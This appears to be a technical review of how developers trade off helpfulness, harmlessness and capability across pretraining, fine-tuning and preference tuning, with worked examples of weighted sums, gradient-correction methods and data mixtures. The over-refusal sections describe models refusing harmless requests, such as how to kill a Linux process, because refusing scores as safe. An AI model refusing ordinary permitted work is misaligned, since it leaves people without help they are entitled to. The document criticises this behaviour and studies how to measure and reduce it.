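# Balancing competing objectives across pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning of language models

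## What is traded off in training a language model, and when?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model in stages, and at each stage they lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what they want. They want a single model to write working code, state facts correctly, answer ordinary questions usefully, and refuse to help with a poisoning. Training that improves one of these can damage another. Most methods that explicitly balance such objectives are used in the last stage, in which people or other models judge the answers. Whether the earlier and much larger stages are a better place to balance them is an open question.

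### Stages and losses

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict a very large body of text, token by token, by minimising

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in this loss depends on whether a document is true or decent. Predicting a racist forum post well lowers it just as predicting a proof does. What developers control is the data mixture, the proportions in which web pages, code, academic papers and other sources enter training. If source $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the tokens, the expected loss is $\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$, which is a weighted sum of objectives whether or not anyone thinks of it as one.

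Midtraining continues training with the same loss, but on selected documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later tuning stages (together called post-training). Such a phase typically mixes general data with extra code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the developers of the Nemotron-4 models used 8 trillion tokens for general pretraining and 1 trillion for midtraining. Most of the midtraining text had already been used in pretraining and was reweighted towards better sources. A smaller part added question-and-answer examples and more text from domains where the model was weak.

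In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example prompts $x$, each paired with a target answer $y$. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but usually includes only the answer's tokens: $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

Preference tuning uses comparisons. For one prompt a judge sees two answers and marks one as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model $r$ to these judgements by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. They then train the language model $\pi$ to maximise

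$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, set it out, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with

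$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Minimising it raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The order of training stages varies between pipelines. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. It also includes a version of the open model Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining and midtraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Many pipelines, including Olmo 3's, also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, which needs no preference judgements.

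### Competing objectives and the Pareto front

Capabilities compete with one another even when safety is not an objective. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a midtraining stage for Steerling-8B, intended to improve mathematics and code and to recover reasoning and knowledge that had declined late in pretraining. The paper tested four data mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. Only one, which had added code, improved on the pretrained model on every benchmark.

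The main conflict in the safety literature is between helpfulness, meaning useful answers to what people ask, and harmlessness, meaning no assistance with harm. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports results from using RLHF to tune Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, for a single reward at a time. Three public reward models scored the results on a normalised scale. Tuning for helpfulness alone gave 0.76 on helpfulness and −0.23 on harmlessness. Tuning for harmlessness alone gave −0.79 on helpfulness and 0.42 on harmlessness.

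The trade-off between factuality and human preference is less clear. A model that learns only to please will agree with users who are wrong, and Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, attributes this failure to optimising purely for helpfulness. But when Zhou and colleagues trained models to answer questions from a given text, giving more weight to factuality did not lower the overall human preference score much. Objectives can differ without conflicting badly, so the extent of the conflict has to be measured.

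Comparing models on several objectives at once needs a definition of "better" that does not assume a price for each. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model that no attainable model dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such models form the Pareto front; Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, give the same definitions for losses, with the inequalities reversed. Six invented models show how it works:

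| Model | Ordinary requests answered well | Harmful requests refused | Status among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | on the front |
| B | 80% | 70% | on the front |
| C | 75% | 65% | dominated by B |
| D | 60% | 85% | on the front |
| E | 50% | 85% | dominated by D |
| F | 0% | 100% | on the front |

There is no reason to choose C or E, whatever one's priorities. The choice between A, B and D depends on how much one cares about each column, which the definition doesn't specify. Model F refuses everything but is still on the front because no other model refuses every harmful request, so being Pareto optimal doesn't by itself make a model good. In practice, the full set of attainable models is unknown, so researchers train several models with different priorities and plot the front of those.

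### The usual costs of safety training

Model F is an extreme case of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A more ordinary case is a model that will not explain how to kill a Linux process. Over-refusal arises because refusing is always a safe answer if training scores only harm. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness and generally worse on helpfulness, which they suggest may be because "harmlessness can be trivially achieved by refusing to reply". Paunova names over-refusal as the typical failure of safety-focused models and warns that hard safety constraints can cause it. An attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, therefore means little unless the refusal rate on harmless requests is also reported.

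Safety training also makes the model worse at unrelated tasks such as algebra or programming, because these skills and safe behavior depend on the same weights. This loss of capability is often called the alignment tax. The penalty term in RLHF exists partly to limit it. Zhou and colleagues call the term crucial for keeping outputs diverse and for preventing the model from optimizing the reward so far that its text gets worse.

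A single helpfulness score cannot distinguish over-refusal from capability loss. The −0.79 in the harmlessness-only run above could come from refusals or from worse answers, which need different remedies. Over-refusal can be addressed by training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and capability loss by using more of the original kind of data or smaller training steps.

### Balancing at the last stage

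The standard approach in preference tuning is to use a separate reward model for each objective and run RLHF on the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$. Each choice of weights produces one model, and a range of choices approximates the Pareto front, but each point requires a full reinforcement-learning run. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reviews methods that need less compute. Some researchers train one expert per objective and merge the experts' weights or predictions. Others train a single model to follow a trade-off stated in its prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Lee and colleagues take this second approach and report that training took 8.95 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to train one model per trade-off.

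Direct preference losses drop the reinforcement learning. Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, starts with a reward model for one objective, say harmlessness, and then trains on preference pairs for the other, helpfulness. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\Delta - \frac{1-w}{w}\big[r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y_w)-r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y_l)\big]\right).$$

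If the more helpful answer is also the safer one, the bracket is positive and the model has to favour that answer more strongly to achieve the same loss. If the more helpful answer is dangerous, the bracket is negative and the push towards it weakens or reverses. In theory, the optimum is the same as that of RLHF on the weighted sum. Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO), from Agnihotri and colleagues, replaces the weights with minimum thresholds. It maximises the probability that judges prefer the model's answers on a primary objective, minus a drift penalty, while keeping the corresponding probability for each secondary objective $i$ above a threshold $b_i$. Each constraint has a multiplier that grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks once the model satisfies it. Since good thresholds aren't known in advance, the algorithm periodically resets them to a fraction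 of what the model recently achieved. Because the thresholds move with the model, they are a weaker guarantee than the term "lower bound" suggests.

On 10,000 examples from a safety dataset, MODPO produced fronts at least as good as those of weighted-reward RLHF, using 4.0 GPU-hours per model instead of 13.8. In the three-objective test on Zephyr, MOPO's better variant scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. It dominates MODPO, which scored 0.04, −0.09 and 0.08, but not PARM, which steers outputs with a single reward model and scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. The ranking of methods is tentative because each team ran the comparison that favours its own method, and both relied on automatic scorers. The evidence that single-reward tuning damages the objectives it ignores is stronger, since those gaps are several times larger.

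### Why look earlier?

In their January 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues observe that multi-objective work on language models "largely focuses on the RLHF stage", and they recommend extending it to other stages, naming pretraining and inference (the use of the finished model). They do not name SFT, though they list two systems, MFTCoder and CoBa, that balance several tasks during fine-tuning. Of the seven approaches that Lee and colleagues tabulated in 2026, one trains by SFT and none involves pretraining, so the observation still holds. But it covers only methods described as multi-objective. Anyone who sets a data mixture, filters out toxic pages or writes example refusals for SFT is also making a trade-off, usually without plotting a Pareto front.

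The early stages of training use far more data than the later ones, and a newcomer might expect them to matter for that reason alone. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining (counting a phase on long documents) and 45 billion of post-training, so post-training made up about 0.7% of the total. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion, which puts post-training at about 0.3%. Preference data are only a small part of the post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without its reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million examples for SFT and 150,000 pairs for DPO.

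Volume is a poor argument by itself, since a short final stage can still have the last word. The mathematics of preference tuning supplies a better one. The model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which means that preference tuning reweights answers that earlier training already made possible. Suppose one answer earns a reward 1 higher than another. With $\beta = 0.5$, a setting that Zhou and colleagues used, its relative odds grow about sevenfold; with $\beta = 0.1$, which they also used, about 22,000-fold. An answer that began a million times rarer than its rival stays rare in both cases. By the same formula a harmful answer becomes less probable and never quite impossible. The judges' choices have a similar limit when, as in the usual set-up, the fine-tuned model writes the answers they compare: they cannot prefer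 what it does not produce.

Some developers already plan their early stages around the later ones. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) added instructions and worked reasoning to the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training. They judged candidate data mixtures partly by how well the resulting models could be tuned afterwards. Their aim was capability rather than safety.

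There are also good reasons to doubt that trade-offs should be settled early in training. With a small enough $\beta$, preference tuning can override much of what the model learned before, and later training in general may erase what the early stages put in. Early decisions also take longer to revise. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, and within those 9 days the team ran each stage several times with different settings. Finally, a trade-off fixed in pretraining applies to every later use of the model, but a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers need different trade-offs.

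The claim that earlier stages matter is best treated as a hypothesis: that balancing objectives during pretraining, midtraining or SFT gives a better trade-off between capability, helpfulness and harmlessness than preference tuning can reach alone, and that this gain survives later training. A fair test compares models that differ only in the early stage and then receive identical later training, and reports attack success, over-refusal and capability together. If the model balanced only at the end does as well on all three, the hypothesis fails.

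## How do methods for balancing objectives work?

Some balancing methods combine the losses into one number and train as usual. Others compute a separate gradient for each loss and change the gradients before every update. The same formulas apply at every stage of training, because a loss can be the next-token loss on code, the SFT loss on example refusals or a preference loss for harmlessness. The stages differ in whether each objective has a usable loss and in how much compute its gradient takes.

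### Combining the losses

A weighted sum of $m$ losses is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^m w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

If all the weights are positive, a model that minimises the weighted sum of losses is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. But some Pareto-optimal models don't minimise the sum for any choice of weights. Suppose only three models are attainable: P with losses (1, 4), Q with (4, 1) and R with (2.8, 2.8). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on the first loss and $1-w$ on the second, P's weighted sum is $4-3w$, Q's is $1+3w$ and R's is always 2.8. The smaller of P's and Q's sums is never above 2.5, so no weights select R. A developer who swept $w$ from 0 to 1 would get Q, then P, and might conclude that no model lay between them.

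On a graph, the straight line from P to Q passes through (2.5, 2.5), and R lies above it. If R were at (2.4, 2.4), it would lie below the line, and equal weights would select it. In their survey, Chen and colleagues state the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of the front, or only the endpoints if the whole front is concave.

Minimax scalarization, also known as Tchebycheff scalarization, minimises the worst weighted loss instead of the total:

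$$\min_\theta \max_i\; w_i\,\big(L_i(\theta) - z_i\big),$$

where $z_i$ is a reference value, usually the best that training on objective $i$ alone could achieve. With equal weights and $z_i = 0$, P and Q both score 2 and R scores 1.4, so minimax selects R. It continues to do so as long as the weight on the first loss is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Sweeping the weights can reach every part of the front, concave or not.

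The drawback is that the maximum has a kink wherever a different objective becomes the worst, and gradient methods converge slowly on such functions. At the rate given in the survey, halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Away from the kinks, only the worst objective contributes to the gradient, so a step can make the others worse. In a pretraining mixture, minimax shifts sampling towards the sources on which the model does worst. Lee and colleagues apply minimax to trade-offs rather than losses. While their prompt-steered model trains, a second process keeps shifting the requested trade-offs towards those on which it does worst.

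Constrained training singles out one objective and sets limits on the rest:

$$\min_\theta L_1(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i(\theta) \le b_i \ \text{ for } i \ge 2.$$

The usual way to enforce a limit is to give each constraint a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$, train on $L_1 + \sum_i \mu_i (L_i - b_i)$, and after each step update

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \mu_i + \rho\,(L_i - b_i)\},$$

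where $\rho$ is a step size. The multipliers in MOPO work on the same principle. If the second loss must not exceed 3, P is ruled out and R beats Q, so the constraint selects the balanced model.

Training with a multiplier may still fail to reach R. For any fixed $\mu$, the training objective is a weighted sum, which is lowest at P when $\mu<1$ and at Q when $\mu>1$. If training fully minimised this sum between updates to $\mu$, the model would alternate between P and Q and never settle on R. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, note that multiplier methods can become unstable when the losses are non-convex (not bowl-shaped), as they are for neural networks.

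### Correcting the gradients

Let $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of loss $i$, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. A small step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta d$ changes loss $i$ by about $-\eta\langle g_i, d\rangle$, so the loss falls if the inner product of $g_i$ and $d$ is positive and rises if it is negative.

In a model with only two weights, a task gradient of $(3,0)$ and a safety gradient of $(-1,1)$ conflict because their inner product is $-3$. Their sum is $(2,1)$. A small gradient descent step using this sum lowers the task loss, since the sum's inner product with the task gradient is $6$, but raises the safety loss, since its inner product with the safety gradient is $-2+1=-1$. The two losses count equally in the sum, but the task gradient is about twice as long and outweighs the safety gradient.

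PCGrad (short for projecting conflicting gradients) removes from each gradient the part that points against another. Whenever $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle < 0$, it replaces

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\, g_j,$$

and then adds up the results. In the example the task gradient becomes $(3,0)+\tfrac{3}{2}(-1,1)=(1.5,1.5)$, which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. The safety gradient becomes $(-1,1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(3,0)=(0,1)$, perpendicular to the task gradient. The sum is $(1.5,2.5)$. Its inner products are $4.5$ with the task gradient and $-1.5+2.5=1$ with the safety gradient, so both losses fall. With two objectives PCGrad never raises either loss to first order. With more, it makes the projections in random order, and a later one can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. SafeGrad, a method for safe fine-tuning, projects only the task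 gradient.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha = \arg\min_{\alpha_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1} \Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\rVert^2.$$

With weight $\alpha$ on the task, the average is $(4\alpha-1,\,1-\alpha)$, and its squared length is smallest at $\alpha = 5/17$. That gives $d=(3/17,12/17)$. The inner product of $d$ is $9/17$ with the task gradient and $-3/17+12/17=9/17$ with the safety gradient, so both losses fall by the same amount.

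Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for the direction that most helps the worst-served objective, but only within a fixed distance of the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d \min_i \langle g_i, d\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d-g_0\rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert, \qquad 0 \le c < 1.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary averaging, and a larger $c$ allows a stronger correction. In the example, $g_0=(1,0.5)$ and $c=0.5$ gives roughly $(0.60,0.90)$, which lowers both losses. With $c$ below about 0.32, the safety loss would still rise.

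| Method | Direction | Inner product with task gradient | Inner product with safety gradient | Weight on safety that gives the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 6 | −1 | 50% |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.5 | 1 | 65% |
| MGDA | (3/17, 12/17) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 71% |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.60, 0.90) | 1.81 | 0.29 | 64% |

As the last column shows, each corrected direction is also a weighted sum of the two original gradients, with more weight on safety. In this example, any fixed weight on safety between 60% and 75% would also lower both losses. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad always amounts to rescaling the losses by factors that change from step to step. MGDA does so by definition.

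### Obstacles before preference tuning

Training on a sum of losses requires only the gradient of the sum, which takes one backward pass (the computation of how each weight affects the loss). The correction methods need a separate gradient for each objective. For a model with 8 billion weights, one gradient takes 16 GB at two bytes per number, so four objectives need 64 GB on top of the model itself.

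The extra time can be large. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than the plain sum. MGDA took at most 2.4 times as long as the plain sum because it compared gradients only at the last layer that the tasks shared. This shortcut was unavailable in their robot-control experiments, where all tasks shared the whole network. One run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. A language model resembles the robot controller because it uses the same weights to produce every kind of text.

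Large models also train on many processors at once, each of which stores only part of the weights and gradients. Normally the processors combine each piece of the gradient as soon as it is ready, then free the memory. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, point out that global correction prevents this because it needs every objective's full gradient before anything can be combined. They instead apply MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad separately to each block of weights that the processors already exchange. This takes only one block of extra memory, regardless of the number of objectives.

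Hoang and colleagues tested the block-by-block version of CAGrad in SFT on eight languages, treating each language as an objective and using four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. On average, it scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on those languages than SFT that sampled them equally. It did not prevent forgetting, as Llama-3.1-8B's reading comprehension score fell from 59.1 before fine-tuning to 57.2 with CAGrad and 56.6 with equal sampling. In theory, the method is also weaker than correcting gradients over the whole model, because each block can settle on its own weighting of the languages and training can stop at points where a whole-model correction would still find an improvement. The result shows that gradient correction is feasible in SFT at this scale, but the objectives tested all had the same kind of loss.

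Pretraining has no such loss for safety, since the next-token loss treats harmful text like any other. Whether text is harmful also depends on its use, because a poison-control nurse and a poisoner may need the same page about a toxin. Developers have to create a safety gradient, for instance by scoring documents with a classifier or mixing in example refusals. The gradient method then inherits the classifier's errors or the narrowness of the examples. Measuring how often the model refuses harmful questions would not help early in pretraining, because the model cannot yet answer questions.

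Even with accurate gradients, taking steps that lower every loss can still produce a poor final model. MGDA stops at any Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. For example, if the task gradient is $(3,0)$ and the safety gradient is $(-1,0)$, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 cancel them, so MGDA stops. PCGrad stops too, because the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Both stop even if the model is poor at both objectives, whereas following the plain sum, $(2,0)$, would keep reducing the total loss.

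These methods also may not settle on the balance a developer wants. If the task loss in the worked example were ten times as large, with gradient $(30,0)$, MGDA would cut the task's weight from 29% to about 3%, because it finds the shortest weighted average by giving less weight to longer gradients. Changing the units of a loss can therefore change the trade-off. In practice, users of MGDA rescale the gradients first, but the rescaling rule then helps to set the balance. The gradients are also noisy because each comes from a small batch of examples, so an apparent conflict can be due to chance.

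### The case for tuned weights

If every corrected step is a weighted sum, well-chosen fixed weights might work just as well. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested this on machine translation in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*. They trained one model to translate English into French and Chinese, using about 41 million French examples and 26 million Chinese ones. They set the weights through the data mixture, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%.

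The sweep traced out a Pareto front, and MGDA, PCGrad and three related methods all reached that front but did not improve on it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned hardly changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights. When Romanian, with only 610,000 examples, replaced Chinese, a sampling split of about 30% to 70% was best for both languages, so there was no trade-off on held-out text. The correction methods missed this split because they kept the weights nearly equal.

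Xin and colleagues also found that computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. A network four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum of the task losses, ran at a similar speed and improved the whole Pareto front.

They trace many reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. In their tests, changing which few learning rates they tried moved the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore look better than a weighted sum only because the weighted sum was badly tuned.

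Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum. They compared it with specialised optimisers on three image datasets and on sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks. No optimiser consistently beat the baseline once it included standard measures against overfitting. They argue that methods such as MGDA do not fully minimise the total loss, which helps a model that would otherwise memorise its training data. In their image experiments, stopping ordinary training early worked about as well. If reducing overfitting is the main benefit of these methods, they should help less in pretraining, where a model sees most documents only once or a few times and is less likely to overfit.

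These experiments used small networks (the base translation model had 120 million parameters), and every objective was a capability. They also depend on sweeping the weights, and developers don't repeat a frontier pretraining run nine times to find the best mixture. A method that found a good balance in a single run would still be valuable, provided it was the balance the developer wanted. In the translation tests, the best correction method changed with the importance assigned to each language. MGDA ranked first when French counted for 90%, but PCGrad and GradNorm, another of the methods tested, ranked above it when the languages counted equally.

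### What no weights can reach

Xin and colleagues cite a theorem showing that if the losses were convex, each point on the front could be reached with some choice of weights, so no algorithm could beat a well-chosen weighted sum trained to convergence. With non-convex losses, a model like R can exist. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows that such models do occur, even in a very simple network with a shared linear layer of width $q$ followed by a separate linear output for each of $k$ tasks.

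If $q \ge k$, the shared layer has room for all the tasks to reach their own optima at once. The front is then a single point, and a weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it. If $q < k$, the tasks compete for room. Hu and colleagues analyse the extreme cases $q=1$ and $q=k-1$ and prove that the attainable results form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces that cross one another. With three tasks and $q=1$, there are four surfaces, three of which meet at a point that is Pareto optimal and treats the tasks evenly. Optimising a weighted sum can't end at that point, because each of the three surfaces has nearby points with a better total. The points that weighted sums miss therefore tend to be the balanced ones, which developers often want. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on a real dataset, specialised optimisers also found balanced solutions that weighted sums did not reach.

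The proof shows that such gaps can exist, and the translation experiments show that they need not matter. It is uncertain how far the proof applies to language models. A large model has enough capacity to learn both French and Chinese, which suggests that capability objectives are closer to the harmless case $q \ge k$. Helpfulness and harmlessness are different because both apply to the same answer to the same prompt, and even a wider network can't explain how to build a bomb and refuse to explain it in one answer.

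Hu and colleagues propose randomization, which gets around the gap without a new optimiser. In the three-model example, choosing between P and Q by coin toss gives average losses of (2.5, 2.5), which beats R on both. A language model already samples its answers, so it could in principle learn such a mixture. Lu and Jiang cite earlier theory on when weighted sums can recover the whole front, but that theory relies on strong assumptions about randomness. The average may also be the wrong measure for safety, because a model that behaves like the dangerous one for half its users is not moderately safe.

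### Evidence from preference tuning

Preference tuning avoids most of the obstacles. It often involves only two objectives, each with its own labelled pairs, and its datasets are small. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, a paper from February 2026, apply CAGrad there with one DPO loss per objective. In their version $g_0$ is the sum of the gradients under the user's weights $w_i$, and the update is

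$$d = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\, \frac{\sum_i \tilde p_i g_i}{\lVert \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i\rVert}.$$

Ordinary CAGrad uses correction weights $p_i$, chosen to help the worst-served objective. When a user gives an objective a low weight, CAGrad tends to give it a high $p_i$, which undoes the user's choice. The clipped version caps each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.

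Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping reduces the 0.7 to 0.2. Since the formula uses only the direction of the correction, weights of 0.3 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0.6 and 0.4. The second objective, which was being neglected, still gets extra help, but less than it would without clipping. If CAGrad had put all its correction weight on that objective, clipping would have had no effect because it wouldn't have changed the direction.

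Chen, Li and colleagues compared the method, which they call RACO, with two others that need no reward model: a weighted sum of DPO losses and AMoPO, which adapts its weights during training. One task was to summarise Reddit posts well and briefly. These objectives conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs of summaries, where the better summary was the longer one. Across five settings of the weights, on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and brevity than the other two methods. With 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality on the Llama model, but only RACO also improved brevity.

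On BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to potentially harmful prompts, RACO also had the better front for helpfulness and harmlessness on four Qwen and Gemma models. The judge, GPT-5.1, was told to put harmlessness first. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, GPT-5.1 chose RACO's answers over those of the other methods in 53% to 77% of comparisons. When harmlessness had most of the weight, some of these rates fell below half. In those cases, RACO was slightly less harmless than the other methods but considerably more helpful.

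This is better evidence than a comparison with one arbitrary weighting, because the weighted sum had the same sweep. But RACO has an extra setting, $c$, which the team tuned for each model family, choosing 0.4 for some models and 0.8 for others. The scores come from automatic judges and don't separate attack success from over-refusal.

The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than the experimental results. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that training with their method converges to points where the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero, but training on a plain weighted sum converges to such points too. Any advantage over the weighted sum must therefore come from which of these points training reaches, or from the path it takes in a limited number of steps. The proof assumes exact gradients rather than small batches, and it does not show that the final model is Pareto optimal.

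Lu and Jiang got less encouraging results when they tested nine balancing methods in reinforcement learning. These included a weighted sum, a smoothed form of minimax, a multiplier method and MGDA, but not PCGrad or CAGrad. The models earned rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems. Lu and Jiang define cross-objective interference as one objective falling well below its earlier peak while another improves. They ran the nine methods and one of their own on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. MGDA did worst on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, where accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak.

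Most of the damage came from training on the objectives together. Lu and Jiang's model finished at 0.535 when trained for accuracy alone and at 0.359 when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards. Yet the usual gradient test showed no strong conflict between the objectives, so a method that acts only on conflicting gradients might have changed little.

Lu and Jiang explain the drop with covariances instead. Let $s$ be the combined reward and $r_m$ the reward for objective $m$. After a small update of size $\eta$ in the space of answer probabilities, the expected reward for that objective changes by

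$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\big],$$

where the covariance is over the answers $y$ that the model currently gives to a prompt $x$. An objective improves if the answers with a high combined reward also tend to do well on it. Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 across answers, brevity has 0.16, and their covariance is −0.06 because short answers are more often wrong. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the combined reward is $0.5\times0.04-0.5\times0.06=-0.01$, so training makes the model less accurate while the total reward rises. With 70% of the weight on accuracy it is $+0.01$, and brevity's is still slightly positive, so both improve.

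Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever this covariance, estimated during training, falls below a target. With the highest target on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, eventually to 74% of the total. The sophisticated method was in effect a schedule of rising weights, which fits what Xin and colleagues argued about tuning. COVER also failed to stop a collapse in a summarisation task, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The covariance rule applies only to the next small step, and in that task the covariance was negative for only about 2% of prompts, so it gave little sign of the collapse.

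The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Eighteen of the 19 cases of interference occurred on two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same procedure, only the weighted sum caused interference, and nearly all the other methods improved every objective. This favours the specialised methods, though the comparison is based on single runs. Accuracy fell on every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B-Base.

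Lu and Jiang suggest a cause that is present in the model before tuning. In their analysis, training on a combined reward can stall near answers that satisfy only the easy objectives, and this is more likely if the model initially gives the best overall answer little probability. The analysis gives only sufficient conditions and relies on the strong assumption that the gradients from different tokens reinforce one another. It is consistent with the limit implied by the RLHF formula, that rare answers tend to stay rare after preference tuning. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models had different pretraining, but they also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot show that pretraining was the cause.

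## Can the pretraining data mixture serve several goals at once?

Some of the conflict in preference tuning may start in pretraining, where a developer's main control is the data mixture. Researchers have built many methods for choosing mixtures, some for several goals at once, but so far the goals have all been capabilities.

### Why a mixture is a weighted sum

The expected pretraining loss is a weighted sum of the losses on each source, or domain, and the same holds for its gradient. If training draws each sequence $x$ from domain $k$ with probability $w_k$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of that domain's loss $L_k$, the expected gradient is

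$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\nabla \ell_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[\nabla \ell_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_k w_k\, g_k = \nabla \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta).$$

The first step splits the average by domain, and the last is valid because the weights don't depend on $\theta$. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, derive the same identity for the loss itself. A batch of 700 web sequences, 200 code sequences and 100 mathematics sequences therefore gives a noisy estimate of $0.7g_{\text{web}}+0.2g_{\text{code}}+0.1g_{\text{maths}}$. Every pretraining run already scalarizes its objectives in this way, combining the domain losses into one weighted sum without extra computation.

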